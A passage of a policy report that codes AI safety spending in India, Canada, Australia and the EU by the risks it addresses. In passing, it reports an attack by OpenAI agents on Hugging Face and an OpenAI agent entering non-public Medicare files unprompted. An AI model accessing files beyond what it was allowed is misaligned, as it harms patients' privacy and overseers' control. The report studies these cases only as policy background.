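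None of these figures measures what Safe and Trusted AI has spent. The ministry gave the December 2024 table in reply to a question about the "utilisation" of the money across the pillars, but the table lists only allocations. According to the private website veda.ng, a parliamentary answer in February 2026 again gave each pillar's allocation but not its spending. If the safety pillar had spent money at the same rate as the Mission, it would have used about ₹0.5 crore, or $64,000, by the end of 2025. It may well have spent faster, since the ministry had selected eight safety projects while it was still considering bids to supply computing.

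Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the computing pillar had "disbursed" over ₹1,100 crore in subsidies, mostly for Indian generative AI models. That is about four times what the entire Mission had spent by December 2025. The figure probably includes subsidies the government has promised but not yet paid, which would make it closer to an obligation than to actual spending.

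### The thirteen projects

The ministry listed the first eight projects in its December 2024 answer. MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced five more, which a committee chose from over 400 proposals. Both lists give titles, themes and recipients but no funding amounts or abstracts, so the coding below is less certain than for the American grants. The table shortens the longer titles and uses "fairness and privacy" for fairness, privacy and transparency.

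| Project | Recipients | Category |
|---|---|---|
| **First round, 2024** | | |
| Machine unlearning in generative foundation models | IIT Jodhpur | Fairness and privacy, broad share |
| Synthetic data and a framework for reducing bias | IIT Roorkee | Fairness and privacy |
| Bias mitigation in health care systems | NIT Raipur | Fairness and privacy |
| Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Fairness and privacy |
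| Robust privacy-preserving models | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Fairness and privacy |
| Tools for assessing the fairness of a model | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Fairness and privacy |
| ParakhAI, a toolkit for participatory algorithmic auditing | Civic Data Labs | Fairness and privacy |
| Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment for language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Standards and measurement, broad share |
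| **Second round, 2025** | | |
| Saakshya, for deepfake detection and governance | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Fairness and privacy |
| AI Vishleshak, for detecting deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic services | Criminal misuse, outside both shares |
| Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur | Fairness and privacy, or cybersecurity |
| Gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Fairness and privacy |
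| Anvil, for penetration testing of generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Security of AI systems, broad share |

The strict share is zero by number of projects, and the broad share is three out of 13, or 23 per cent. Nobody can calculate the broad share by money without the award sums. The strict share by money would also be zero if the titles describe the projects accurately, however the ministry divided the grants.

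The machine unlearning project counts toward the broad share because unlearning can remove weapons knowledge as well as personal data. Privacy is the more likely purpose, since the ministry runs the project under the heading of responsible AI and doesn't mention weapons. Still, this is the project most likely to change the strict share. If the full proposal turned out to be mainly about weapons knowledge, one project in 13 would meet the strict test.

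Anvil qualifies for the broad share because penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, could show whether someone can get round a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Track-LLM qualifies because a general method for assessing the risks of language models could include the most serious ones. It would no longer qualify if its "risk assessment" covered only matters such as misleading answers.

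The word "security" in the DIAT project's title could mean protecting an AI system or using AI in security work. The second meaning is plausible because DIAT is a defence technology university, and it would make the project partly an application of AI. AI Vishleshak also goes beyond AI risk, because signature forgery predates AI.

Three of the five projects in the second round are about deepfakes. The call had also invited proposals on watermarking, stress testing, ethical frameworks, and risk assessment and management, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Work on catastrophic risk would have fitted best under risk assessment, but the ministry's list of winners has no project under that theme. The roughly 400 unsuccessful proposals would show whether the committee rejected proposals on catastrophic risk or received none.

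### A safety institute without its own budget line

India announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025. A month earlier, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told parliament that it had consulted companies, academics and civil society about the institute's scope and model (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The ministry did not answer a member of parliament's questions about whether the institute would advise or regulate, and how the government would select the institute's members.

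The plan is for the institute to have a hub within the IndiaAI Mission and spokes at universities, companies and other organisations, which do the technical work. In May 2025, IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the Mission, invited organisations to apply as partners. Each partner would set up a "cell" for the institute on its own premises, and the hub would assign it work and pay it through a grant. Applicants needed to have expertise and infrastructure already, so the institute can use staff and equipment that its own budget does not cover.

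The institute appears to have no money beyond the Safe and Trusted AI line. IndiaAI places it under that pillar, and neither the five-year plan nor the Mission's annual budget lists a separate sum for it. The government fixed the Mission's total ten months before it announced the institute. The total was unchanged in the February 2026 answer, which put the safety allocation at about a fifth of the amount for overheads. Officials therefore seem to have made the pillar responsible for the institute without increasing its ₹20.46 crore budget. They could still pay for some of the hub's staff from overheads or move money from an underspent pillar. Since the institute's partners are to take up projects under the same heading, adding an estimated institute budget to the cost of the 13 projects would probably count some money twice.

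The institute had produced little by late 2026. IndiaAI's call for partners described it as already established in May 2025, but the ministry was still advertising for a director a year later, according to *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Hindustan Times. The article also says no Indian organisation is devoted solely to testing the models released to Indian users. Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, reports that the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, described the institute's "formal constitution" that month as still to come. The number of projects was 13, the same as a year earlier.

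Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". His university is involved in two of the programme's 13 projects. The ministry told parliament that its safety targets for 2025–26 were a framework for ethical AI and eight Indian-made tools. It said the Mission had met "many" of its targets that year but did not say which.

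The government has moved faster on other parts of its plan, though the two bodies it has created are not substitutes for a testing laboratory. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the ministry set up a group to coordinate AI policy between ministries and an expert committee to advise it.

### Why India chose these subjects

The government wants AI tools that suit India. IndiaAI says the institute will use Indian datasets and take account of the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". A model that passes a fairness test written in English for American users may still produce unfair results in Hindi or Tamil, or make mistakes about caste that the test doesn't cover.

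The rest of the Mission makes such mistakes more likely to matter. The Takshashila Institution notes that all 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech concerned practical uses in fields such as farming, education and public administration. The government also wants citizens to reach public services through Indian-built models in many languages, by speech as well as text. If farmers come to rely on a chatbot for advice, a study of whether it gives women worse answers is clearly worth funding.

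Officials also worry about deepfakes. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, describes rules that require online platforms to act promptly against misinformation and deepfakes. Enforcing these rules takes tools that can tell real recordings from fake ones. The ministry also expects the new detection projects to strengthen forensic work, and the forensic service helping to build AI Vishleshak could use it in fraud cases.

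The projects therefore match the label as India defines it. The Cabinet created the pillar to support "Responsible AI projects", including Indian-made tools, checklists and guidelines. In February 2026 the ministry described the pillar's focus as bias, unlearning, privacy, auditing, deepfakes, risk assessment and ethical frameworks, according to Lokmat Times. The name would mislead an analyst who uses "safety" in the narrower sense.

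India could also reasonably leave most tests of catastrophic risk to others. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and the British institute already spends far more than ₹4 crore a year testing many of them. Foreign organisations are less likely than Indian ones to check an agricultural chatbot for bias against Indian women.

The *Hindustan Times* article argues against relying on foreign tests. Its main concerns are that India cannot check whether a model works in Indian languages and conditions, that its armed forces need systems they can trust, and that other countries are writing the standards. Much of the testing it asks for would count as general reliability, so a working institute could address these concerns and still have a low strict share. Zee News' *India proposes Techno-Legal framework for AI governance to balance innovation and risk* describes a government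 white paper that gives the institute a similar agenda of content authentication, bias and cybersecurity. The institute's official mandate includes preparing India for "next-generation AI systems", which could cover loss of control, but IndiaAI has not said what this involves.

Officials' concerns may be widening. In October 2026 Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails. The ministry had chosen all 13 projects before either event. Shrivastava said the Mission would add more projects once the institute formally exists.

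## Safety institutes and adoption support in Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia each have an AI safety institute, and both governments have announced safety funding together with funding to promote AI use. The share spent on safety in the strict sense depends heavily on which budget is used as the total. In Canada, C$1 million for alignment research is about a third of the safety grants whose amounts are known, 2 per cent of the institute's budget, and 0.04 per cent of the AI package that created the institute.

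### Canada's C$2.4 billion package

The package that the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) announced shortly before the 2024 budget had six parts.

| Item | C$ million | Share | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for researchers and companies | 2,000 | 83.2% | Administration and computing |
| Regional agencies, for AI start-ups and adoption | 200 | 8.3% | Adoption support |
| AI Assist, for small and medium-sized firms | 100 | 4.2% | Adoption support |
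| Training for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | 50 | 2.1% | Outside both shares |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2.1% | Mixed |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 | 0.2% | Regulation, outside the strict share |

The government said the package would help people develop and adopt AI and "ensure this is done responsibly". Counting the whole package as safety spending because of that phrase would overstate the institute's budget by a factor of about 48. The announcement gives a sum for every item, so this mistake is easy to avoid.

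Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's summary of the package is less clear. It describes one aim as leadership on "responsible and safe AI adoption", which makes safety sound like a kind of adoption. It also leaves out the commissioner, who was to receive C$5.1 million to enforce a law that Parliament had not yet passed.

### Following the institute's C$50 million

The largest known part of the institute's money goes to a C$27 million research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The other C$23 million has to cover the institute's own office and any work by the National Research Council, the federal government's research body. Neither of the government's two accounts of the funding breaks that C$23 million down further. The council's total AI spending doesn't show how much goes to the institute's work, because the council also runs AI Assist, an adoption support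 programme with twice the institute's budget.

*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme's directors planned to start with known current and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility that a superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. This plan suggests a lower strict share than the British institute's, though it could still include catastrophic-risk work, since large cyberattacks and models that help somebody make a weapon are current risks.

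The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* entry for the agreement with CIFAR lists expected results that include collaboration, advice for policymakers and the training of skilled staff. These could apply to any research programme, so the entry is little help in coding the funding by the harms studied.

CIFAR's awards are more informative.

| Awards | Number | Known sum | Subjects | Category |
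|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst Grants, 2025 | 10 | C$1 million | Misinformation, generative AI, autonomous systems | Mostly reliability or transparency; one possibly strict |
| Alignment Project, 2026 | 4 | Up to C$1 million | Alignment of advanced AI | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects | 8 | Just over C$1 million | Indigenous data, certification of AI, persuasive bias | Fairness, privacy and transparency; some standards |
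| AI safety networks | 2 | Not known | Synthetic evidence in courts, linguistic inequality | Fairness, privacy and transparency |

Each of the first ten grants was for C$100,000 over one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The most likely candidate for the strict share is a project led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions (CKPG Today, 2025, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). Bengio often warns about loss of control, but the project belongs in the strict share only if its proposal gives that danger as the reason for the work. Otherwise it belongs in the broad share.

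The four alignment projects are the clearest catastrophic-risk work. They belong to the British-led Alignment Project, whose stated concern is misaligned AI, and each can receive up to C$165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). If all four received the maximum, C$1 million would last about 18 months. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* also mentions a "$29-million research initiative". That figure is the total from all the project's funders, but it is easily confused with CIFAR's own C$27 million programme.

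CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. Among the eight winners, CIFAR highlighted work on who controls data about Indigenous peoples, how to certify AI systems for professional work, and how to protect democratic processes from persuasive bias. None of the highlighted subjects was how governments might stop a dangerous model, though a political scientist could have proposed such a study. CIFAR also says the projects will help keep AI "aligned with human welfare", so a keyword search for "aligned" could wrongly add all eight to the alignment total.

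The two networks appear in a list of CIFAR headlines on Granted AI, a website for people seeking grants. A faked recording could send an innocent person to prison, and a system that misunderstands a dialect could keep its speakers from getting a public service. Both are serious harms, but the networks' work falls under fairness, privacy and transparency.

### How the unit changes Canada's strict share

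Four of the 24 awards (17 per cent) fund catastrophic-risk work, or five (21 per cent) if Bengio's project is counted. The four account for about a third of the roughly C$3 million in awards whose amounts are known. Including the two networks, whose amounts are missing, would lower that share. If the networks cost C$1 million together, for example, it would fall to a quarter.

These awards make up only about 6 per cent of the institute's budget, so the next table shows the C$1 million for alignment alongside two assumptions about the institute as a whole.

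| Unit | Total, C$ million | Alignment awards only | If a third of the institute's money qualifies | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package | 2,405 | 0.04% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Institute | 50 | 2% | 33% | 100% |
| Awards with known sums | About 3 | 33% | – | – |

The 2 per cent is a minimum, because everything without a published award is counted as unrelated to catastrophe. The 33 per cent is not a good estimate for the whole institute either, because the institute's staff may do quite different work from the researchers it funds.

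Whether to use the whole package or the individual awards depends on the claim. The claim that Canada put C$2.4 billion into safe AI refers to the package, and at least 97.9 per cent of that falls outside the strict share even under the most generous coding. Anyone describing the kind of research the safety institute supports should use the awards and also report how little of the budget they cover.

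### Australia's "safe and responsible" measure

Australia announced less money but labelled it more explicitly as safety funding. In the 2024–25 budget papers, the government committed A$39.9 million over five years under the title "Supporting Safe and Responsible AI". The stated purpose was to support "the adoption and use" of AI in a safe and responsible manner.

| Part | A$ million | Share | Category |
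|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre and an advisory body | 21.6 | 54% | Mainly adoption support |
| Policy, analysis and reviews of regulation | 15.7 | 39% | Mostly standards, outside the strict share |
| National security risks from AI | 2.6 | 7% | Possibly catastrophic-risk work |

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* calls the National AI Centre the government's "flagship organisation for engaging with industry". The measure moved the existing centre from CSIRO, the national science agency, into the department, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). Jones's *Responsible AI gets $39.9 million in the federal budget* (2024) points out that the investment was not entirely new, because the previous budget had set aside A$102.2 million to help businesses take up quantum technology and AI. Funding the centre under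 a safety heading therefore looks partly like relabelling.

The advisory body was closer to safety work. AAP's *Budget reveals plans to generate AI rules restrictions* reports that its first job was to identify high-risk uses of AI and propose mandatory restrictions. The budget papers do not separate its cost from the centre's, and the government later dropped the plan.

Part of the policy money funded reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law. These reviews could protect patients, shoppers and artists, but they do not address weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Only the A$2.6 million for national security could count towards the strict share, and the budget papers do not name the security risks it covers. That money might equally fund work on espionage or foreign disinformation, so the strict share is between zero and 7 per cent of the measure.

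Even the A$39.9 million overstates the new spending. The yearly totals in the budget table, including two negative years, add up to only A$15.7 million, because the industry and home affairs departments were to meet part of the cost from existing funds. Policy and regulation were allocated exactly the same amount, A$15.7 million. This may be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that only the policy work received new money, while the departments paid for the centre and the security work from existing budgets. The Department of Home Affairs line is zero in every year, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is correct, the strict share of the new money was zero.

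### The Australian AI Safety Institute

In November 2025 the Australian government announced a separate safety institute. The Treasury's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* gives it A$29.8 million over four years, starting with A$3.6 million in 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Because of rounding, the yearly figures add up to A$29.9 million, so reports use both totals. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* incorrectly described the funding as just under A$30 million a year for four years, about four times the real budget.

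At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the institute had so much less money than its foreign counterparts. Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, replied that the investment was "substantial" and that the institute would grow stronger over time. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* compares the institute's funding with a British budget of A$120 million a year and a Canadian one of $50 million over five years. Canada's institute averages C$10 million a year, fairly close to the Australian average of about A$7.5 million, while Britain's has about 16 times as much as Australia's.

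By then the government had appointed Kate Conroy, who led AI work for the Royal Australian Air Force, as general manager for AI governance, and was recruiting more staff. The institute is part of the industry department and gives advice but does not regulate. The table lists the tasks that *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) sets out, plus two that came later.

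| Task | Category |
|---|---|
| Evaluate emerging AI capabilities | Catastrophic-risk work where the tests concern weapons, large attacks or loss of control |
| Help ensure that companies follow the law, including on fairness and transparency | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
| Advise on changes to legislation | Depends on the harm |
| Share research on frontier AI with Britain | Probably catastrophic-risk work in large part |
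| Give technical expertise to a proposed AI regulator | Probably catastrophic-risk work in large part |

Australia's agreement with the UK dates from May 2026. The two countries' institutes will track how frontier systems could assist cyberattacks, develop good practice for testing and possibly exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* adds that they plan joint research on new ways to measure and manage risks. The agreement shows what the Australian institute intends to study, but the announcement gives no budget.

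The proposal for a regulator followed an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into public and non-public files linked to an old data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. As far as the published accounts show, no attacker was directing the agent, so this was a small failure of control. In November ministers proposed requiring frontier AI companies to allow independent tests of their models and report incidents quickly, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published draft legislation, a starting date or a definition of the companies covered.

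The institute's strict share cannot be calculated from this information, because the government has not said how much each task costs. The institute's published tasks do not include giving grants, so there are no awards to code either. If half the institute's budget went to catastrophic risk, the strict share of the two Australian measures together would be 21 per cent, or 25 per cent if the 2024 security money also counted. The combined share could not exceed 46 per cent even if the institute's whole budget qualified. The maximum for the 2024 measure alone remains 7 per cent.

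### Whether safety serves adoption

Both governments argue that people will not use AI they do not trust. Ayres said the institute would make Australians "confident to use this game-changing technology safely", and began a press conference on its funding with the economic opportunities (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). Canada's research programme aims to make safety go "hand-in-hand" with adoption. British ministers said much the same about the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund.

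The argument that a safety institute increases adoption is plausible, but the Canadian and Australian announcements offer no evidence for it. It is weaker for some tests than others, since a hospital buying a diagnostic tool has little reason to ask whether AI models help with biological weapons. The Medicare incident suggests a stronger link for work on loss of control, since patients may well refuse to share data with any AI system if agents keep getting into health records.

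People who want a larger institute also use the economic argument. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) proposes A$100 million a year, nearly 13 times the planned long-term budget, and says it could make Australia a leader in a growing industry. This argument could affect which tests the institute chooses, because a government that wants to build confidence may prefer work that reassures buyers.

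A joint budget heading for safety and adoption is unnecessary, and it can mislead readers whether or not safety helps adoption. A reader concerned about catastrophic risk may see A$39.9 million for "safe and responsible AI" when at most A$2.6 million could address that risk. A reader who wants help for businesses may also be misled, since the National AI Centre shared its A$21.6 million with the advisory body and may have received no new money. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) make a related complaint about policy in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, describing the official safety plan as little more than "a single dot point".

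Some work serves both safety and adoption. For example, a guide that shows a small firm how to check an AI tool for errors makes the tool safer and the firm more likely to use it. Budgets can still list the two kinds of spending separately. Australia divided its 2024 measure into three parts and gave the safety institute its own line in the 2025 update. The institute was to receive A$29.8 million, while the government's own use of AI was to receive A$225 million, about seven and a half times as much.

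## The EU AI Office and Horizon Europe's trustworthy AI grants

The European Union (EU) pays for AI work through a regulator, the European AI Office, and through research grants, and officials use the word "trustworthy" for both. About 62 per cent of the office's €9 million tender for outside help with AI safety is for catastrophic-risk work. The published description of a €15 million research topic on robust AI does not list catastrophic risk as a purpose. Spending on the office's own staff is harder to classify, because much of their work is checking safety tests that companies have run.

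The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in January 2024. According to the OECD, its mandate includes representing the Commission in international AI forums as well as enforcing the law. The Commission also tasks it with promoting "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". In July 2025, while bids for the safety tender were still open, the office offered separate funding for trustworthy AI in health, energy and reconstruction. One aim, according to the Commission's *AI for Public Good* (2025), was better cancer imaging. Cancer imaging is an application of AI and falls outside both shares, although the money came from the same office under a similar label.

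### The €9 million tender

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the European Commission seeks contractors to help the AI Office check this work. Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk. For each, the contractor runs workshops to identify how harm might happen and at what point a risk becomes unacceptable, builds tests that only the Commission can see, and briefs officials on new developments. The office can also order special studies, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards.

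The values below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post encouraging safety organisations to bid.

| Lot | € million | Contractor | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.80 | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Cyber offence | 2.00 | Not known | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Loss of control | 1.80 | Not known | Catastrophic-risk work |
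| Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | Lead not known; FAR.AI is a subcontractor | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 | Technopolis Group and partners | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
| Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 | Not known | Standards and measurement, broad share |

The strict share is €5.6 million, or 62 per cent, and the broad share is 74 per cent. The software lot serves all five kinds of risk, and dividing its cost among them in proportion to their budgets would raise the strict share to 70 per cent.

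A later notice, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives an estimated value of €9.33 million but does not show which lots changed. If the extra €250,000 went to one or more lots and none shrank, the strict share is between 60 and 63 per cent. The office's actual spending may differ more than that, because bidders compete on price and the special studies are ordered on demand.

"Systemic risk" is a wider category than catastrophic risk. Three of the five risk lots match the three routes to catastrophe almost exactly, while the other two concern manipulation and harms such as bias and threats to free speech. Counting every systemic risk as catastrophic would give a strict share of 88 per cent.

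The winners of two lots have described their contracts. FAR.AI, a non-profit, will spend three years on threat models, tests and assessments of advanced models for the first lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). SecureBio, one of its partners, had already won a contract from CAISI for similar biological tests (SecureBio, 2026), so CAISI buys at least some of its biological expertise from outside. The Technopolis Group, which won the sociotechnical lot, is working with research organisations including TNO and Algorithm Audit until the end of 2028. The Commission's contract award notices should identify the other winners and give the final prices.

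A search of research grants would miss all six lots of the EU AI Office's safety monitoring tender. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and that programme exists mainly to get digital technology into use. The tender notice's procurement code stands for "evaluation consultancy services", which could describe reviews in almost any field.

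### How many people work on safety

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, get access to their models for testing and order the providers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

Published staff numbers vary with the date and with who counts as safety staff.

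| Source | Whole office | Safety unit or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| The Next Web, July 2026 | – | 36 |
| tportal, citing Politico | – | 37 |
| Dagens PS, August 2026 | About 145 | About 35 |

The first row comes from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The others come from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. That is so close to the size of the existing unit that the report may be describing the same people, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

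On these counts, roughly a quarter of the office works in the safety unit. The unit's cost is less certain. If 36 people each cost €120,000 a year, including office space and support, the unit costs about €4.3 million a year. Adding about €3 million a year for the tender gives a little over €7 million, around a tenth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. Doubling the assumed €120,000 would still leave the total below a fifth of that budget.

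The comparison with AISI understates the EU's effort. AISI pays for its own tests, while the AI Act makes companies pay to assess their own models, so the EU's public budget covers only checking those assessments.

### How to code a regulator's staff

An official at the AI Office who finds a flaw in a company's test for loss of control has done safety work herself. A coder could reasonably count all the office's salaries as administration, since that category includes office salaries. This would be correct for NSF, which funds outside researchers, but at the AI Office it would give the safety unit a strict share of zero, even if its staff did only safety work all year.

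It would be better to classify enforcement staff by the harm their checks are meant to prevent, and keep the administration category for people whose work doesn't support any particular check.

| Task | Category |
|---|---|
| Check a provider's tests for weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Check its assessment of manipulation or threats to fundamental rights | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
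| Set qualifications for outside evaluators of the most capable models | Split among the risks they evaluate |
| Check what providers disclose about training data | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
| Check that companies label chatbots and synthetic images | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
| Recruit staff or manage the office's accounts | Administration and computing |

The third task is a real example from the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invites people to a workshop on how independent and well qualified such evaluators should be. The task counts partly as catastrophic-risk work because many of the evaluators will test for the three routes to catastrophe.

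One official may do several of these tasks in a week, so a job title isn't enough to classify a post. Timesheets would show how officials divide their time, but regulators rarely publish them. Case files are a reasonable substitute, since each request for information or access concerns a particular model and usually a particular risk. An auditor could ask the Commission how many requests it made under each heading without asking which companies received them.

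Until those figures exist, the tender offers a rough guide. The three catastrophic-risk lots make up 70 per cent of the money for the five kinds of risk. If the safety unit divides its time the same way, the equivalent of 25 to 28 people do catastrophic-risk work, or nearly a fifth of the office. The true figure could be quite different, because a lot's price depends on the cost of its tests, and a biological study may need expensive specialists but little of an official's time. If everyone in the unit worked on catastrophic risk, the share would be 25 to 29 per cent, or slightly higher if lawyers in the compliance unit handled some of the same cases.

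Enforcement priorities could also change the strict share without any change in the budget. Dagens PS quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who warned the Commission against putting all its enforcement effort into cyber risks and loss of control. She wants it to cover the full range of risks rather than set priorities based on headlines. Following her advice would lower the strict share.

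### New posts and work outside the office

The office hopes to hire about 40 contract staff during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) makes this depend on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget from 2028, so this is planned rather than current spending. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the new staff will be divided between the safety and compliance units, which together employ 71 people.

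The safety unit's share of the office would rise from about a quarter to 42 per cent if all 40 joined it, and fall to 20 per cent if they all joined the compliance unit. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, may favour compliance. According to the Council of the EU, it would give the office oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models. Much of that work would concern everyday products.

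Some planned posts may stay empty. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described trouble recruiting for senior roles, and tportal reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Counting approved posts as filled would overstate what the unit did in those months.

The office's staff list also leaves out some related work. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, coordinated a group of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. JRC (2025) describes their task as finding practical ways to decide which models count as general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks. Because this work concerns which models face the strictest rules, it belongs at least in the broad share, but the AI Office's costs do not include the centre's.

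### Robust AI in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, publishes calls for proposals, each divided into topics with their own descriptions and budgets. One topic in a 2024 call, "Explainable and Robust AI", is a natural place to look for safety research.

The CORDIS page *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* calls for AI that is "robust, safe and reliable when operating in real-world conditions". It also calls for meaningful explanations, attention to fairness, and systems "aligned with rights and obligations" in Europe. "Aligned" here means following the law, not keeping an advanced system to its developers' goals. *Explainable & Robust AI*, a presentation by Dham, an adviser at the EU's delegation to India, adds more reliable generative AI and a better understanding of the limits within which a system stays robust.

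The topic as a whole therefore belongs under general reliability, though it also includes a good deal of transparency work. Its strict share is zero unless a project's main purpose, according to its own description, is to address one of the three routes to catastrophe. A method for finding the limits of any generative model could count toward the broad share.

The topic's €15 million budget could fund two projects of the expected size, €7.5 million each. If it did, the broad share could only be zero, half or all of the money, and one doubtful decision would change it by 50 percentage points.

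The topic drew 131 of the call's 183 proposals, according to DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021* (2024), although it had only about a fifth of the call's budget. If two proposals won, the success rate would be 1.5 per cent, which gives applicants a strong incentive to repeat the topic's vocabulary.

Two mistakes could inflate the total. The first is adding the topic's cancelled version to the later one, which would turn €15 million into €45 million. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-01-06* records that the Commission first planned the topic at €30 million in another call and cancelled it in November 2023. The second is searching by call instead of topic, which would bring in projects from three other topics. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02* (2024) gives the whole call's budget as €72.5 million, nearly five times the topic's.

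A 2025 topic comes closer to catastrophic risk. Its projects are to develop ways to evaluate the "capabilities and risks" of general-purpose models, partly to help the AI Office enforce the law, according to Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04*. The topic counts as standards and measurement and can go in the broad share, though individual projects might qualify for the strict share. Its expected outcomes do not contain the words "trustworthy", "robust" or "safe", so searching outcomes for those words would miss this topic and find the less relevant one.

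To repeat the count, an auditor should search CORDIS for these two topic codes:

- HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02
- HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04

The auditor should run a second search of Horizon Europe projects starting from 2023 to 2026, using the terms "trustworthy AI", "robust AI", "safe AI", "general-purpose AI" and "loss of control". The auditor should then remove duplicates by project number, record the EU contribution to each project, and categorize its stated objective. The total should be published with the list of projects, because CORDIS adds new projects as the Commission signs grants.

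In June 2026 HaDEA (2026), the agency that manages many of these grants, presented six projects for a workshop on robust and trustworthy AI. One of them, AIXPERT, is building a platform to make AI systems explainable, accountable and transparent, so it belongs under fairness, privacy and transparency. HaDEA picked the six for the workshop, so they are not a random sample.

### What the Commission knows about its AI spending

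The Commission could in principle do this count itself, but in 2024 it had no "accurate overview" of the AI projects the EU was funding. That was the finding of the auditors who had corrected its climate total, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The problem is more basic than the one with climate, where the auditors could at least dispute the coefficient on each programme. Without a reliable list of AI projects, nobody can work out what share of them concerns safety, however that word is defined.

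The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) also found that the EU's investment targets were too vague and that the Commission had not updated them. According to the report, the Commission aimed to spend €1.5 billion on AI from 2018 to 2020, or €500 million a year, and then double that to €1 billion a year from 2021. A separate target of €20 billion a year covers all public and private investment across the EU, not just the EU budget.

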